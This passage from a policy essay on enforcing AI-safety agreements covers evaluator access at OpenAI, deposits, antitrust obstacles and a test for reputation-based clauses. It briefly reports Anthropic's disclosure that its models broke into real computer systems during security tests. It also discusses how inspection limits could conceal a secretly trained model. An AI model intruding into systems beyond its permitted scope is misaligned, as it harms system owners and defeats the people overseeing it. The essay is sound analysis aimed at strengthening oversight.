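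Preparing for an inspection can uncover breaches. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It found a fourth while collecting transcripts to give METR, in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

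OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot that followed as much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is one of the four groups taking part and set out the terms of its work in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. If they want more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

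Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If B broke its promise by secretly training a model, such a rule would keep that model out of a public report. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the response would depend on the committee, not on customers or rivals.

A second group, Apollo Research, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

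Both groups may tell the public when OpenAI's restrictions have limited their conclusions, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Drafters could build on this by making an unjustified refusal a breach. Other parties would then have to prove only that a company had kept an inspector out, not what it was hiding.

The parties could also have one team inspect all of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so rivals have already accepted a common assessor. Sharing one set of findings would make the parties less likely to disagree about who cheated and punish different companies.

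### Joining, joint action and trust

Large penalties can discourage developers from joining, as the fine window showed. An honest developer in the example gains 1 point a round from mutual compliance. If inspectors wrongly report it in 5 percent of rounds, it loses an average of 0.14 points a round with a deposit of 2.8 points, or 0.7 with a deposit of 14. A false report may also end the cooperation. Most companies would probably refuse the larger deposit in any case, since it equals an honest developer's gains from 14 rounds.

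Letting members appeal to a neutral panel before the agent keeps a deposit would reduce this problem. Drafters can also rely more on the threat of withdrawing benefits from members. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters and helping poorer countries pay for monitoring. Like expulsion, the threat of losing these benefits does not discourage anyone from joining.

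To discourage countries from staying out, MIRI also proposes denying nonmembers advanced chips and banning imports of their AI services. These measures could bring in reluctant states, but only if the few countries that control chip production agreed to give up the sales. MIRI's proposal for inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern would also be useful in a much less ambitious agreement.

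American antitrust law may prevent companies from responding together. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and Felstead (2026) warns in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts could see a coordinated pause as an illegal restriction on output. An agreement among rivals to stop dealing with a violator could raise similar problems. Companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear a lawsuit.

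A company runs less legal risk if it decides on its own how to respond to a public finding than if it agrees on a response with others, because the law requires proof of an agreement. Drafters could therefore have an independent inspector publish the facts and leave each member to act alone. The drawback is again second-order free-riding, since each member may leave the punishing to others.

Congress could remove more of the risk by amending a law that already protects some joint research. Felstead suggests extending it to temporary, reviewable limits on output that reduce a specific danger. In the meantime, companies could ask the Justice Department to review an agreement before they sign it. In 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, opposed withdrawing official guidance on cooperation between competitors. He is now a vice chair of the White House task force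 that deals with the accord's signatories, which may make new guidance more likely.

Formal penalties might also displace the trust or vigilance they are meant to support, as intermediate enforcement seemed to do in the laboratory experiments on contracts. A small fine for AI developers could do the same if customers took it as a sign that the state was handling the problem. Nobody has measured whether SB 53 has had this effect.

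Strong enforcement also worked in the experiments, so they do not support avoiding penalties altogether. They suggest that drafters should either make a penalty large enough to deter a breach on its own, or make clear that it is too small to do so and give customers the information they need to protect themselves. Letting the parties vote on the penalty may also help, since people in the experiments responded better to a fine they had chosen.

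### A test for clauses that rely on reputation

Before relying on reputation to enforce a clause, a drafter can ask four questions:

1. Who would treat a violator worse, and would it be in their own interest to do so?
2. How likely are those people to learn of a breach, and how soon?
3. Would the violator still expect to lose more than it gained if the gain were five times as large, or if another round were half as likely?
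4. What would the violator lose if nobody responded?

If the drafter cannot name anyone in answer to the first question, L should count as zero. If the answer to the third question is no, the clause needs a deposit or another agreed penalty. The answer to the fourth shows whether an existing penalty is large enough.

The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company would save little by breaking this promise, and journalists could find out within days, so the companies will probably keep it even if few customers would leave over a breach. But Stan adds that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so people may not learn much about safety even if the companies keep the promise.

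A promise to delay any model that an auditor finds unsafe would be worth far more, but it would fail the test if the drafters simply added it to the accord. A company could lose its lead by delaying, so it would gain a lot by breaking the promise. Under the accord, a committee of the company's own board evaluates the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so customers and rivals might never learn that the company had ignored a report. Directors who knew would have to act against the company's immediate commercial interest to enforce the promise, and the company would lose nothing if they didn't.

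The drafters could repair the clause by requiring the auditor to publish any finding that a model is unsafe before the company may release it, and by adding a deposit that the company loses if it is caught in a breach. If releasing the model early were worth $2 billion and the auditor caught four breaches in five, the deposit would have to be at least $2.5 billion to deter a breach even if the company's reputation would not suffer.
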